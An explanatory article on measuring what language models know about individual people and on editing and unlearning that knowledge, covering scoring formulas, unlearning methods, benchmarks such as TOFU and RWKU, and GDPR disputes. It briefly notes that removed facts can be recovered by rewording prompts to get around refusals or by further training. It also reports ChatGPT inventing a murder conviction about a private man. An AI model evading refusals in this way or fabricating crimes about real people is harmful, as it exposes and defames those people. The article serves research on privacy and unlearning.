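# Measuring what a language model knows about a specific person, before and after editing or unlearning

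## What it means for a model to know, lose or change a fact about a person

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. Because the web contains so much writing about people, the model can often give a novelist's birthplace or the name of an actor's spouse. It can also get such facts wrong, or produce true details that the person would rather not have shared. To measure what a model knows about a specific person (the target person), researchers ask it questions about that person and score the answers. If someone then tries to change or erase some of that knowledge, the researchers ask the questions again and compare the results.

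Measuring what a model knows about a person is difficult mostly because "knows" is hard to define. A model can answer a question wrongly even when training has clearly left a trace of the fact, or answer correctly by guessing.

### Where the facts sit

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word and longer than a letter. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), uses the name Mia Müller as an example. One common tokenizer cuts it into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model computes how likely each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary is to come next, given the text so far. After "Mü", in many contexts, "ller" will get a higher probability than "he", which would complete "Mühe", the German word for effort. The software around the model picks a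 token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3 has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. During training, software repeatedly shows the model a stretch of text and shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. If the training text contains thousands of statements that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, the parameters end up with values that make "Stephen" very probable after "The author of *The Shining* is". No one creates an entry for King, and the parameters that produce his name also help produce everything else the model writes.

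Models can reproduce some training text word for word. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), a position paper, says this happens more with larger models, longer prompts and passages that occur often in the training data. It treats knowledge of facts as a weaker form of this memorization.

A search engine keeps an index that maps terms to documents, so its operator can stop a page from appearing under someone's name by removing the index entry. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, explains that nothing similar works for a language model because its facts are spread across the parameters, with no link back to the documents they came from. Tracing a fact to the training data is not much easier, because one fact about King may come from a great many pages, and outsiders cannot see the training data for most models, even those whose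 parameters anyone can download.

### Facts as triples

To count facts, evaluators usually represent each one as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and a value. For example, Stephen King's birthplace becomes (Stephen King, place of birth, Portland), and his authorship of *The Shining* becomes (Stephen King, author of, *The Shining*). Staufer takes his triples from Wikidata, a public database that already stores facts about people in this form, with relations that range from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions.

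One triple corresponds to many sentences. "King was born in Portland", "Portland is King's birthplace" and "Which city did King come from?" all concern the same triple, and a model may do well on one wording and badly on another. Triples also cannot capture King's prose style, and they capture the plot of a novel only in fragments.

Describing each fact by its subject and value helps because it forces the evaluator to decide which facts belong to the target person. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for making models forget real people, uses Stephen King as an example. A model that has forgotten him should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*. It should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance, because that fact is about the film of his book and does not have King as its subject or value. Other cases are less clear, such as the name of the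 hotel in the novel. Two careful evaluators might well disagree about whether it is a fact about the book or part of what one knows about King.

### Three senses of "knows"

In the simplest sense, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly when asked. Anyone with access to a chatbot can check this, and it is what matters to most users. But it is a crude test because it measures only the model's output.

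A finer test looks at the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The standard measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model finds a text expected and high when it finds it surprising. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens, averaged over the tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $x_i$ after all the tokens before it. Take the prompt "Stephen King was born in", and suppose that the tokenizer splits the answer into "Port" and "land". If the model gives "Port" a probability of 0.6 and then "land" 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.57, and its negative log-likelihood is about 0.56 in total or 0.28 per token. Jin and colleagues average in this way, while Staufer adds up the tokens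 without dividing. The choice matters when the candidate answers differ in length, because a sum penalises long ones.

A model can answer a question wrongly even when its probabilities show that it has learned something about the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the same prompt a model gives Bangor, the city in Maine where King lived for many years, a probability of 0.30 and Portland, the correct answer, 0.28. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model gets the question wrong. Now suppose that when the prompt is "This person was born in", Portland's probability drops to 0.002. Portland is 140 times more likely with King's name in the prompt, so the model has learned something about where he comes from. Calibrated measurement uses comparisons like this to correct for how likely an answer would be with any name in front of it.

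A model may correctly call a man with a Norwegian name Norwegian even if he never appeared in its training data. The Hamburg commissioner makes the general point that a model can generate plausible personal details that match the training data by coincidence, so a correct detail in the output does not prove that the model memorised it.

In the strongest sense, a model knows a fact if it holds the information internally, whatever it outputs. A model may refuse to say who wrote *The Shining* when asked in English, but answer when asked in French or given a hint. Researchers call this state suppression when it follows an attempt to remove the fact. Staufer notes that attackers can often recover supposedly removed information, either by rewording the request to get around the model's refusals or by training the model a little further. Nobody can list a model's facts by reading its parameters,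 so claims about what it holds internally rest on indirect evidence. Failing to extract a fact shows only that the methods tried did not work. Staufer adds that some researchers doubt that prompts can reveal a model's state of knowledge at all.

### Changing a fact and removing one

Editing means changing a trained model so that it gives a new value for a chosen fact. An editor might replace Portland with Bangor in King's birthplace triple, and would then expect the model to answer Bangor however the question is worded. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by their goals. An editor knows in advance what the model should produce afterwards, while someone unlearning a fact wants it removed, without necessarily having a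 replacement.

This makes unlearning harder to judge, because it is not obvious what a model ought to do where a fact used to be. The classic answer compares it with another model. Divide the training data into a forget set, the material that the model is meant to lose, and a retain set, the material that it is meant to keep. Then train a new model in the same way on the retain set alone. This is the reference model, and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves like it. (Qiu and colleagues call the forget set the "unlearn set" and the reference model the "retrained model".)

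A reference model, which never encountered Stephen King, would not normally refuse to answer questions about *The Shining*. It would respond as it does to any unfamiliar subject, perhaps by confidently naming another horror writer. An altered model that declines every question about King therefore differs visibly from the reference model. Refusal may be acceptable to someone who only wants the answers to stop, but it does not meet the definition.

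Many web pages about the film of *The Shining* also mention King, so a reference model trained without any page that names him would probably know less about the film too. Matching the reference model can therefore conflict with preserving all knowledge of the film.

The reference model is usually unavailable, because training a large model again costs too much and outsiders lack the data. Qiu and colleagues therefore adopt a looser goal, under which the model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set but should preserve all other content. When the target is a whole person, researchers generally use a collection of texts or questions about that person as the forget set. Qiu and colleagues consider requests to forget a person significantly harder to meet than requests to remove particular passages, because facts about one person are connected to facts about others.

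### The main methods

Most unlearning methods train the model further with an unusual objective, so they need text about the target person. Jin and colleagues assume that the original training data is unavailable, so they have the model write descriptions of the target person and use these as a synthetic forget set. In some runs they update all the parameters, and in others they use LoRA, a less compute-intensive technique that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

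Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Instead of lowering the negative log-likelihood of a text, it raises it, so that the text becomes less and less expected. Written as a loss to minimise, it is simply

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(x) = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(x)$$

for each text $x$ in the forget set. This loss has no lower limit. However improbable the text already is, the training can always push further, and the damage can spread to the rest of the model. Qiu and colleagues point to a related weakness of simple methods like this one: a passage about King consists largely of ordinary words that have nothing to do with him, and the training makes those less probable too.

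Negative preference optimisation puts a brake on gradient ascent. It compares the probability $p_\theta(x)$ that the model now gives to a text with the probability $p_0(x)$ that the model gave before unlearning began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(x) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive number that the researcher sets. Differentiating the loss with respect to $\log p_\theta(x)$ shows how hard it pushes on each text:

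$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}, \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

At the start $r$ is 1, so $w$ is also 1. With $\beta = 1$, $w$ falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less probable than it was at the start, and the text then has almost no influence on training. Gradient ascent would still give it full weight. Papers on the method call the frozen original a "reference model", which is an unfortunate name because that model was trained on the whole forget set and is very different from one trained without it.

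Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of texts to favour one over the other. Jin and colleagues use a deliberately false description of the target person as the preferred text and the model's earlier description as the rejected one. The model learns to produce invented facts about the person instead of the real ones.

Rejection tuning, as Jin and colleagues call it, trains a model to refuse questions about a person but does not target the facts themselves. They have the model write questions about the target person, replace its answers with "I do not know the answer", and train it on the result.

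The last method involves no training. The operator uses the prompt to instruct the model to act as if it had forgotten the person. The parameters don't change, so the model still holds every fact it held before, and whether the method works depends on how well the model follows instructions.

Jin and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that models usually refused to answer after the prompt instruction or refusal training, but tended to give wrong answers after gradient ascent or either kind of preference optimisation. A scoring rule that only checks whether the right answer has disappeared would not distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

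Model editing uses some of the same methods. Other editing methods first look for the parts of the network that contribute most to recalling a given fact, then change only those parts.

### Who needs the measurements

The people whom the facts are about have the most at stake in these measurements. Researchers use them to compare methods and to learn how models store facts. Developers edit models to correct errors and keep them current without retraining them from scratch, and they need to know whether a correction worked and what else it changed.

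In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people find out whether and how an organisation is processing their personal data. Under Article 16 they can have inaccurate data corrected, and under Article 17, the "right to be forgotten", they can ask for erasure. These rights correspond fairly closely to the technical tasks. An access request calls for measuring what the model knows, a correction resembles an edit, and an erasure resembles unlearning. Staufer argues that measurement is the neglected task, since existing unlearning methods rely on the assumption that someone has already identified which facts the model holds.

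The right to erasure grew out of a 2014 judgment on search engines by the EU's Court of Justice. Staufer cites figures showing that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results, 84% of them from private individuals. The right is limited because the court required privacy to be balanced against the public interest. Approval rates range from 3.4% to 34.4% for categories such as political information and wrongdoing, and from 48.2% to 96.8% for more sensitive ones such as home addresses and sexual orientation. How the right applies to a language model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, and regulators have answered that question differently.

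### Does a model contain personal data?

The Hamburg commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data. In the commissioner's view, tokens like "Mü" and "ller" are fragments of language that carry no information about any individual, and the learned relationships between them reflect patterns across the whole training text. The Court of Justice has counted vehicle identification numbers and internet addresses as personal data, but the commissioner distinguished these from tokens because they exist to identify a particular person or thing. The commissioner also argued that experiments extracting personal details from models require expert knowledge and access to the training data, which is more effort than the law expects anyone to take into account. On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not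 for the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure that the GDPR is applied consistently across Europe, took a different view that December. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board accepted that models usually contain no separate records, but held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters in mathematical form and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, given all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model or obtain it, intentionally or not, through queries. The board also noted that the personal data a model outputs may be inaccurate, because the model infers it statistically.

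The opinion leaves a lot open. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion and expects national authorities to diverge.

Hamburg's argument about tokens seems weaker than its argument about coincidence. The tests described above measure how the probability of "Portland" changes when King's name comes first, and that change is specific to him, even though no single token contains information about him. An ordinary question, rather than an expert attack, is also enough to get facts about famous people out of a model. Hamburg's case is stronger for little-known people, because a correct detail may well be a lucky guess and an outsider has no training data to check it against. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language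 models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. This statement is about outputs, so it does not contradict Hamburg's legal conclusion, but it casts some doubt on the idea that such reproduction is rare.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

Two cases brought by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, illustrate the dispute. In the first, from April 2024, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). Fortune (2024) identified him as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date. By noyb's account, the company replied that it could not correct the data, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking all information about him. That would filter every triple about him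 instead of editing the one he wanted corrected.

In a second, more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence (noyb, 2025). The murder story was false, and he has never been accused of any crime, but the reply also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb's complaint to Norway's data protection authority asks it to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model (train it further) so that it produces accurate results about him.

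It is hard to say what either remedy would involve. If the model made up the conviction, no document in the training data contains it, so there is nothing to put in a forget set, and a reference model trained without any mention of Holmen might invent something just as bad. The true details may come from training data, or the model may have guessed a large Norwegian city and a plausible family correctly by chance. In a reply quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT to which it had since added online search. Search may well improve the answers by giving the model web pages to read, but it does not show what the parameters would produce without those pages, so anyone measuring the model's own knowledge has to switch search off.

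In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the Holmen complaint as of October 2026. Jansen treats it as an open question whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data.

The law may also change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced the member states' negotiating position on a package of amendments to laws including the GDPR. A new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that many developers already rely on that basis, though its legality has been in dispute. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the plan a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The amendments are not yet law, and negotiations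 will follow once the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. The disagreement between Hamburg and the EDPB over what a model contains would therefore probably outlast the reform.

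## Choosing the people to ask about

An evaluator can test a model on famous people, obscure people or invented ones. A model has almost certainly learned something about a famous person, but from so many documents that nobody can realistically train a reference model without them. Obscure people are more like the people who might ask for erasure, but a given model may have learned nothing about them. With invented people, the evaluator has to train the model on the facts first, but then knows exactly what the model learned and from which texts.

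### Famous people

Jin and colleagues wanted target people who would suit many different models. They took names from the polling company YouGov's ranking of the most famous people of all time, matched each name to a Wikipedia page, and kept the 200 people whose pages had the most views.

They then checked that models had memorised material about these people. They tested Phi-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Wikipedia descriptions of the 200 famous people, descriptions from little-visited Wikipedia pages, pages too new for the models to have trained on, and a public collection of web text. For each text they measured the negative log-likelihood and how much of the exact wording the model reproduced. All three models did best on the famous people, so other researchers can run the benchmark on their own model without first injecting knowledge about these people. Those researchers still need a baseline,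 because Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, and another model may miss some of them before any unlearning.

The drawback of choosing very famous people is that forgetting them is hard to define. In *TOFU*, a benchmark of invented authors, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) question what it would mean for a model to forget a former US president or a global pop star who appears throughout the training data. They also consider erasure much less urgent for public figures.

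### Obscure people

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, deliberately left out celebrities. Their Wikipedia Person Unlearning set (WPU) draws on people in Wikidata whose Wikipedia pages average fewer than 2,000 views a month. OpenAI's GPT-4 used each person's page to write 20 questions and answers about them. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B Chat the questions without the page, kept those it answered correctly and dropped anyone with fewer than four questions left. The final set has 100 people and 476 questions. One question is what position the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach held at Berlin (professor of history).

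This filter ensures there is something to forget, but it makes the set specific to Llama 2. The 100 obscure people were chosen because that one model knew them, so they are a poor sample for estimating how much models know about obscure people in general. They also aren't necessarily private individuals. Wattenbach died in 1897, and another target, José Batlle y Ordóñez, was president of Uruguay.

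WPU also has 1,826 questions about things that the targets' pages link to, such as Rantzau, Wattenbach's birthplace. Another 493 questions are about the 100 people with the most-viewed pages. A model should still answer all of these after unlearning. Liu and colleagues made models forget 2, 20 or all 100 people at once. For the smallest size, they averaged the results over five different pairs, which makes one unusual person less likely to decide the outcome. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) reused the five pairs and ran unlearning separately for each. Such small forget sets resemble real requests, but they leave few questions to score. Sun and colleagues' yes/no test includes only 23 questions in which the proposed answer is true, so each one is worth about four percentage points.

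### Invented people

Maini and colleagues had in mind a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. To control how much information about each person a model was trained on, they had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each.

In a first attempt with 50 authors, the profiles were so alike that a model could get many answers right by guessing. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, many of them in 1975, and their book titles were full of the words "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The researchers therefore fixed details such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a database of real books.

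They then trained Llama 2 7B on all 4,000 pairs. Its ROUGE-L recall rose from 0.36 to 0.98. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. A wrong answer can still score well, so the initial 0.36 doesn't mean that the model knew a third of the facts. For example, one correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and a model that said "Romance" instead would still match most of the words.

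The three forget sets contain 2, 10 and 20 people, or 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the authors. The retain set is everyone else.

Using invented people makes it practical to train a reference model, because the evaluator has to repeat only the last step of training, not the pretraining. For *TOFU*'s largest forget set, the evaluator trains the same pretrained model on the 3,600 pairs about the other 180 authors. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors.

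Testing on invented authors is less realistic than testing on real people. The model learns about the invented authors in a short round of extra training, and the evaluator has the complete list of facts to remove, which nobody has for a real person. Maini and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Information about these invented authors has also been on the web since 2024, so a newer model may have seen it in pretraining, and it is worth asking the model the questions before the extra training.

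*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 1,000 invented actors and film directors, 200 each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Each person has 20 facts, including a street address, phone number and email address, and there is one question per fact. Because each language has different people, researchers can use the set to test whether a method works equally well in French and English, but not whether a fact removed in English is also gone in French.

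*FAME* can also test the deletion of single facts. The forget set consists of whole people in one version of the data, and in the other of particular facts about people whose other facts the model should keep. For example, someone might want their phone number removed but not a list of their films. The two tasks can give very different results. Savelli and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to refuse questions in the forget set, and scored its answers from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the correct ones. With whole people the score fell from 79.5 to 0.1, because the model refused almost everything. With single facts it fell only to 65.4. The reference models scored about 30 on both tasks, so the first score was well below the target and the second well above it. With a 3-billion-parameter model the gap between the tasks was much smaller, with scores of 32.4 for whole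 people and 39.5 for single facts.

### How fame affects what a model can recall

In 2023 Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of about 14,300 questions made from Wikidata triples, each with a popularity score based on Wikipedia page views. They found that models were much more reliable on popular subjects than on obscure ones. *KARLA* (2026) uses the 1,399 PopQA subjects with fewer than 100 page views a week as a hard test.

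Newer measurements show that the effect of popularity depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 600 subjects, not only people, in three bands of popularity. For GPT-5.4, recall (the share of recorded facts that the model produced) was 0.34 in the lower two bands and 0.47 in the top one, while precision (the share of its statements that were correct) fell from 0.69 in the bottom band to 0.62 in the top one. For DeepSeek V3.2, both measures rose with popularity. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed at about 0.09 in all three bands. A more famous person may therefore give an evaluator more facts to test, but the model's statements about that person aren't necessarily more accurate.

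A wrong answer about an obscure person is also weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, because the model may have stored the fact but be unable to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of Wikipedia pages. It measured the share of facts each model had stored and the share of those stored facts the model could produce. In 10 of the 13 models, the gap between popular and obscure facts was substantially larger for the second measure. A model may therefore seem to have partly forgotten an obscure person before unlearning begins.

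### How fame affects unlearning

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, turned 11,600 PopQA questions into UNLamb, a benchmark that compares the unlearning of rare and popular facts. They ranked the questions by the page views of their subjects and used the least-viewed and most-viewed 5, 10 or 15 per cent as forget sets. Before unlearning, they trained each model on all 11,600 questions.

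The table gives ROUGE-L recall for Llama 3.1 8B with 10 per cent forget sets. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Representation misdirection scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes the facts to be forgotten.

| Method | Rare facts: forget set | Rare facts: retain set | Popular facts: forget set | Popular facts: retain set |
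|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Representation misdirection | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove, but the results in the table vary by method and model. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation lowered scores on popular facts further than on rare ones, but did more damage to everything else. The other two methods had little effect on popular facts. In a different model, Gemma 7B, gradient ascent cut the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85.

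The size of the forget set mattered at least as much. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B removed almost nothing when the forget set contained 5 per cent of the facts, but reduced every score to zero when it contained 15 per cent. General tests were a poor measure of the damage. When gradient ascent on popular facts cut the retain score to 0.41, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 67.0 to 65.9 per cent.

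Some of the difference between popular and rare facts may also come from how the model learned them rather than from their popularity. Before the extra training, Llama 3 8B scored 0.54 on the most popular 15 per cent of facts and 0.05 on the rarest. The extra training therefore taught it nearly all the rare facts, but reinforced many popular ones it had already learned in pretraining.

### Injected facts and incomplete forget sets

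Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, directly compared unlearning of injected and pretrained knowledge. They injected knowledge of the invented authors in *TOFU* into Llama 2 7B and chose 20 of those authors as targets. They also chose 20 celebrities, for each of whom the model could already answer 20 questions. They used five methods to remove one person at a time. When the target was a celebrity, the scores for other people and for general knowledge moved together. When the target was an invented author, three of the methods harmed knowledge of the other invented authors more than anything learned in pretraining.

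This suggests that tests on invented people exaggerate the damage to what a model knows about similar people, possibly because the model learned about all 200 authors at once and in the same format, so training against one affects the rest. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used only 20 targets of each type and one model.

The same researchers also studied the case where there is no complete list of facts to remove. They had the model write questions about an invented author, answer them, and check each answer five times, and they kept 20 question-answer pairs that passed every check. To measure how much of the complete list these pairs covered, they matched each one to the most similar pair on that list. They then averaged the similarity scores over the complete list, counting any unmatched fact as zero. The model's lists scored about 0.31, while twenty rewordings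 of a single fact would score at most 0.05.

Unlearning from these lists worked much less well than unlearning from the real list. Ma and colleagues measured success with a p-value from a comparison with the reference model, where a higher value means the two models are harder to tell apart. Negative preference optimisation, combined with training on a retain set, reached 0.53 with the real list and 0.09 with the model's own. Swapping real pairs into the model's list improved most methods without further damage to the model. Lengthening the list from 10 pairs to 40 was a poor substitute, because it raised coverage only from 0.21 to 0.41, took about 36 rounds of questioning instead of one, and did more damage with most methods.

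An evaluator has no complete list of facts about a real person, so they can't calculate coverage. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect the gap to be easier to close for famous people, because a model can recall many connected facts about them given only their names. The facts it recalls about *TOFU*'s fictitious authors are sparse and loosely connected.

### Practical criteria

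**Number of people.** Adding people usually helps more than adding questions, because answers about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. For $n$ people with $m$ questions each, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent questions:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same person. If it is 0.2 (an invented figure), 40 questions split evenly between two people give about as much information as 8 independent ones, while 40 split evenly among ten people give as much as 25.

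The set should include both well-known and little-known people, unless the evaluator cares about only one kind. *ShadowBench* (2026) takes tennis players, actors and technology subjects from the top and bottom 10 per cent by popularity and balances the number of questions between the two groups. Even the subjects in the bottom group have Wikipedia articles of at least 15 sentences, so they are much better known than ordinary private people.

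Page views are a reasonable measure of fame. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), page views had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the probabilities that 22 models assigned to the subjects' names. Other measures can give very different results for the same subject. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that the broadcaster ESPN had at least 15 incoming links in a graph of facts but appeared only once in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

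A model may not know a particular fact about a person even if that person is famous. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which mostly covers institutions and places, found that prominence raised recognition of a name much more than knowledge of a founding year. The evaluator should therefore compare famous and obscure people on the same relations, such as birthplace.

**Shared names.** If two people share a name, an answer that is wrong about one may be true of the other. Invented people can also share names, with each other or with real people. When Savelli and colleagues let a model choose names freely, only 42 to 82 per cent of the names in samples of 50 were distinct, depending on the language. They switched to a name generator, which fixed the repetition, but one of their invented actors, Monica Hughes, has the same name as a Canadian science fiction writer.

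Jin et al. and Li et al. add a short description to each name. Li et al. give the example "Taylor Swift is a renowned American singer-songwriter." This states her nationality and occupation, so if the description is part of the prompt, questions about those two facts don't test the model's knowledge. Liu et al. found aliases for nine of their targets, such as "Pepe Batlle" for Batlle y Ordóñez, and most methods performed about as well when the questions used the alias.

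To test a model on a private individual, the evaluator must first collect correct answers about that person. If the model is commercial, the evaluator may then send some of those answers to the company that runs it. Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both warn that a forget set can leak the information someone wants removed. Li and colleagues add that a malicious user could submit facts about somebody else and have those facts erased without permission.

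Invented people are the obvious choice for testing sensitive details such as home addresses. Historical figures like Wattenbach are a fair compromise when the test needs pretrained knowledge, since the GDPR does not cover the dead. If the test requires living private people, the evaluator should ask for their consent and keep the questions unpublished. Publishing them would put the answers on the web, where developers may collect them to train the next model.

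## Finding out what the model knows before anything is changed

The evaluator needs a baseline, made by asking the model the same questions before anyone changes it. A wrong answer after unlearning is weak evidence of forgetting unless the model could answer correctly before. If a model never learned where Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, it will seem to have forgotten. A lucky guess leads to the opposite mistake, in which the evaluator credits the model with knowledge it doesn't have.

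Results from Jin and colleagues show how much the baseline can matter. They applied negative preference optimisation to Llama 3 8B and to Phi-3 Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. On questions about the target people, Llama 3's score fell by 53.4 points, from 79.6 out of 100 to 26.2, and Phi-3's fell by 28.0, from 51.8 to 23.8. Without the baseline scores, Phi-3 would seem to have forgotten slightly more than Llama 3.

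### Keeping only the questions the model gets right

The simplest way to find out what a model already knows is to ask it more questions than necessary and drop those it gets wrong. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write the questions, dropped those that Llama 3 8B got wrong, and checked the rest by hand. This left 13,131 questions about the target people and 11,379 about things connected with them.

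The filter keeps only facts that Llama 3 knows, so the set omits facts that another model knows but Llama 3 doesn't. The other model also starts from a lower score, which has less room to fall. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Llama 3 and Phi-3, though. On TriviaQA, a general quiz that Llama 3 had not filtered, Phi-3 scored 15.1 and Llama 3 scored 53.5, even though their scores on the MMLU exam were almost equal. Phi-3 does seem to recall fewer facts, but the benchmark's scores alone can't separate that from the effect of the filter.

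An evaluator can filter the questions again for each new model. This gives a fair measure of how much that model loses, but different models will then be tested on different questions. To compare two models directly, the evaluator has to use only the questions that both passed, which will tend to be the easy ones.

Filtering also lets lucky guesses through. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40, with a one in four chance of being right each time. It will pass about 70 questions, of which 10 are guesses. If the evaluator then rewords the questions and the model guesses afresh, only two or three of those 10 will be right again. The score falls from 100 to about 89 per cent even though the model hasn't changed. The evaluator can easily correct for this by asking the unaltered model the surviving questions again, in new wording, and using the second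 score as the baseline.

### Measuring how well the model predicts a passage

Questions cover only the facts that someone thought to ask about. A broader approach is to measure how well the model predicts whole passages about the person.

Exact memorisation counts how often the model reproduces the wording. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of a passage, lets it write the next $N$ tokens by always choosing the most probable one, and checks them against the original. Repeating this from every position in a passage $x$ of $T$ tokens gives

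$$\mathrm{EM}(x)=\frac{1}{T-N}\sum_{i=2}^{T-N+1}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{x}_{i:i+N-1}=x_{i:i+N-1}\right]$$

where $\hat{x}_{i:i+N-1}$ is what the model writes after seeing the tokens before position $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

If each word in "Stephen King was born in Portland" is one token and $N$ is 1, there are five words to predict. A model that gets "King", "born" and "in" right, but predicts "is" instead of "was" and "Bangor" instead of "Portland", has an exact memorisation of 3/5, or 0.6, although it has the birthplace wrong. Getting the birthplace right would raise the score only to 0.8, because most of the score depends on ordinary words.

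The negative log-likelihood, averaged over the tokens, takes near misses into account. If "Portland" comes a close second to "Bangor", exact memorisation counts the token as wrong, while the negative log-likelihood is nearly as low as if "Portland" had ranked first. An average of 2.0 per token corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. But like exact memorisation, this measure has the weakness of averaging over every word in the passage.

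Neither number means much alone, since a model can predict much of an English text it has never seen. Jin and colleagues compared four kinds of text, including pages too new for the models to have trained on. The results on those pages show roughly how well a model can do with general language skill alone. The models also did better on the famous people's pages than on the web text, which the researchers treated as training data, so appearing in the training data is evidently not enough to make a passage familiar. Famous people appear in many documents, and the repetition probably helps.

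The comparison still doesn't rule out that celebrity biographies are easier to predict simply because they are more formulaic than other pages. A tighter control would keep the sentence the same and change only the name or the fact.

### WikiMem: comparing the true value with false ones

Staufer's WikiMem is a set of test sentences for finding out what a model knows about a person, with a method for scoring them. He went through Wikidata for relations that apply to human beings, kept the types that fit into a sentence, and dropped any that Wikidata records for fewer than 100 people. That left 243 relations. Each has a plain template, such as "[name]'s occupation is [value]", and ten paraphrases. To get the paraphrases, he had one language model write 50 rewordings of each template and another rank them for closeness in meaning and variety of wording. Each relation also has 100 false values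 drawn at random from the Wikidata entries of other people, such as "philosopher" and "theoretical physicist" for occupation.

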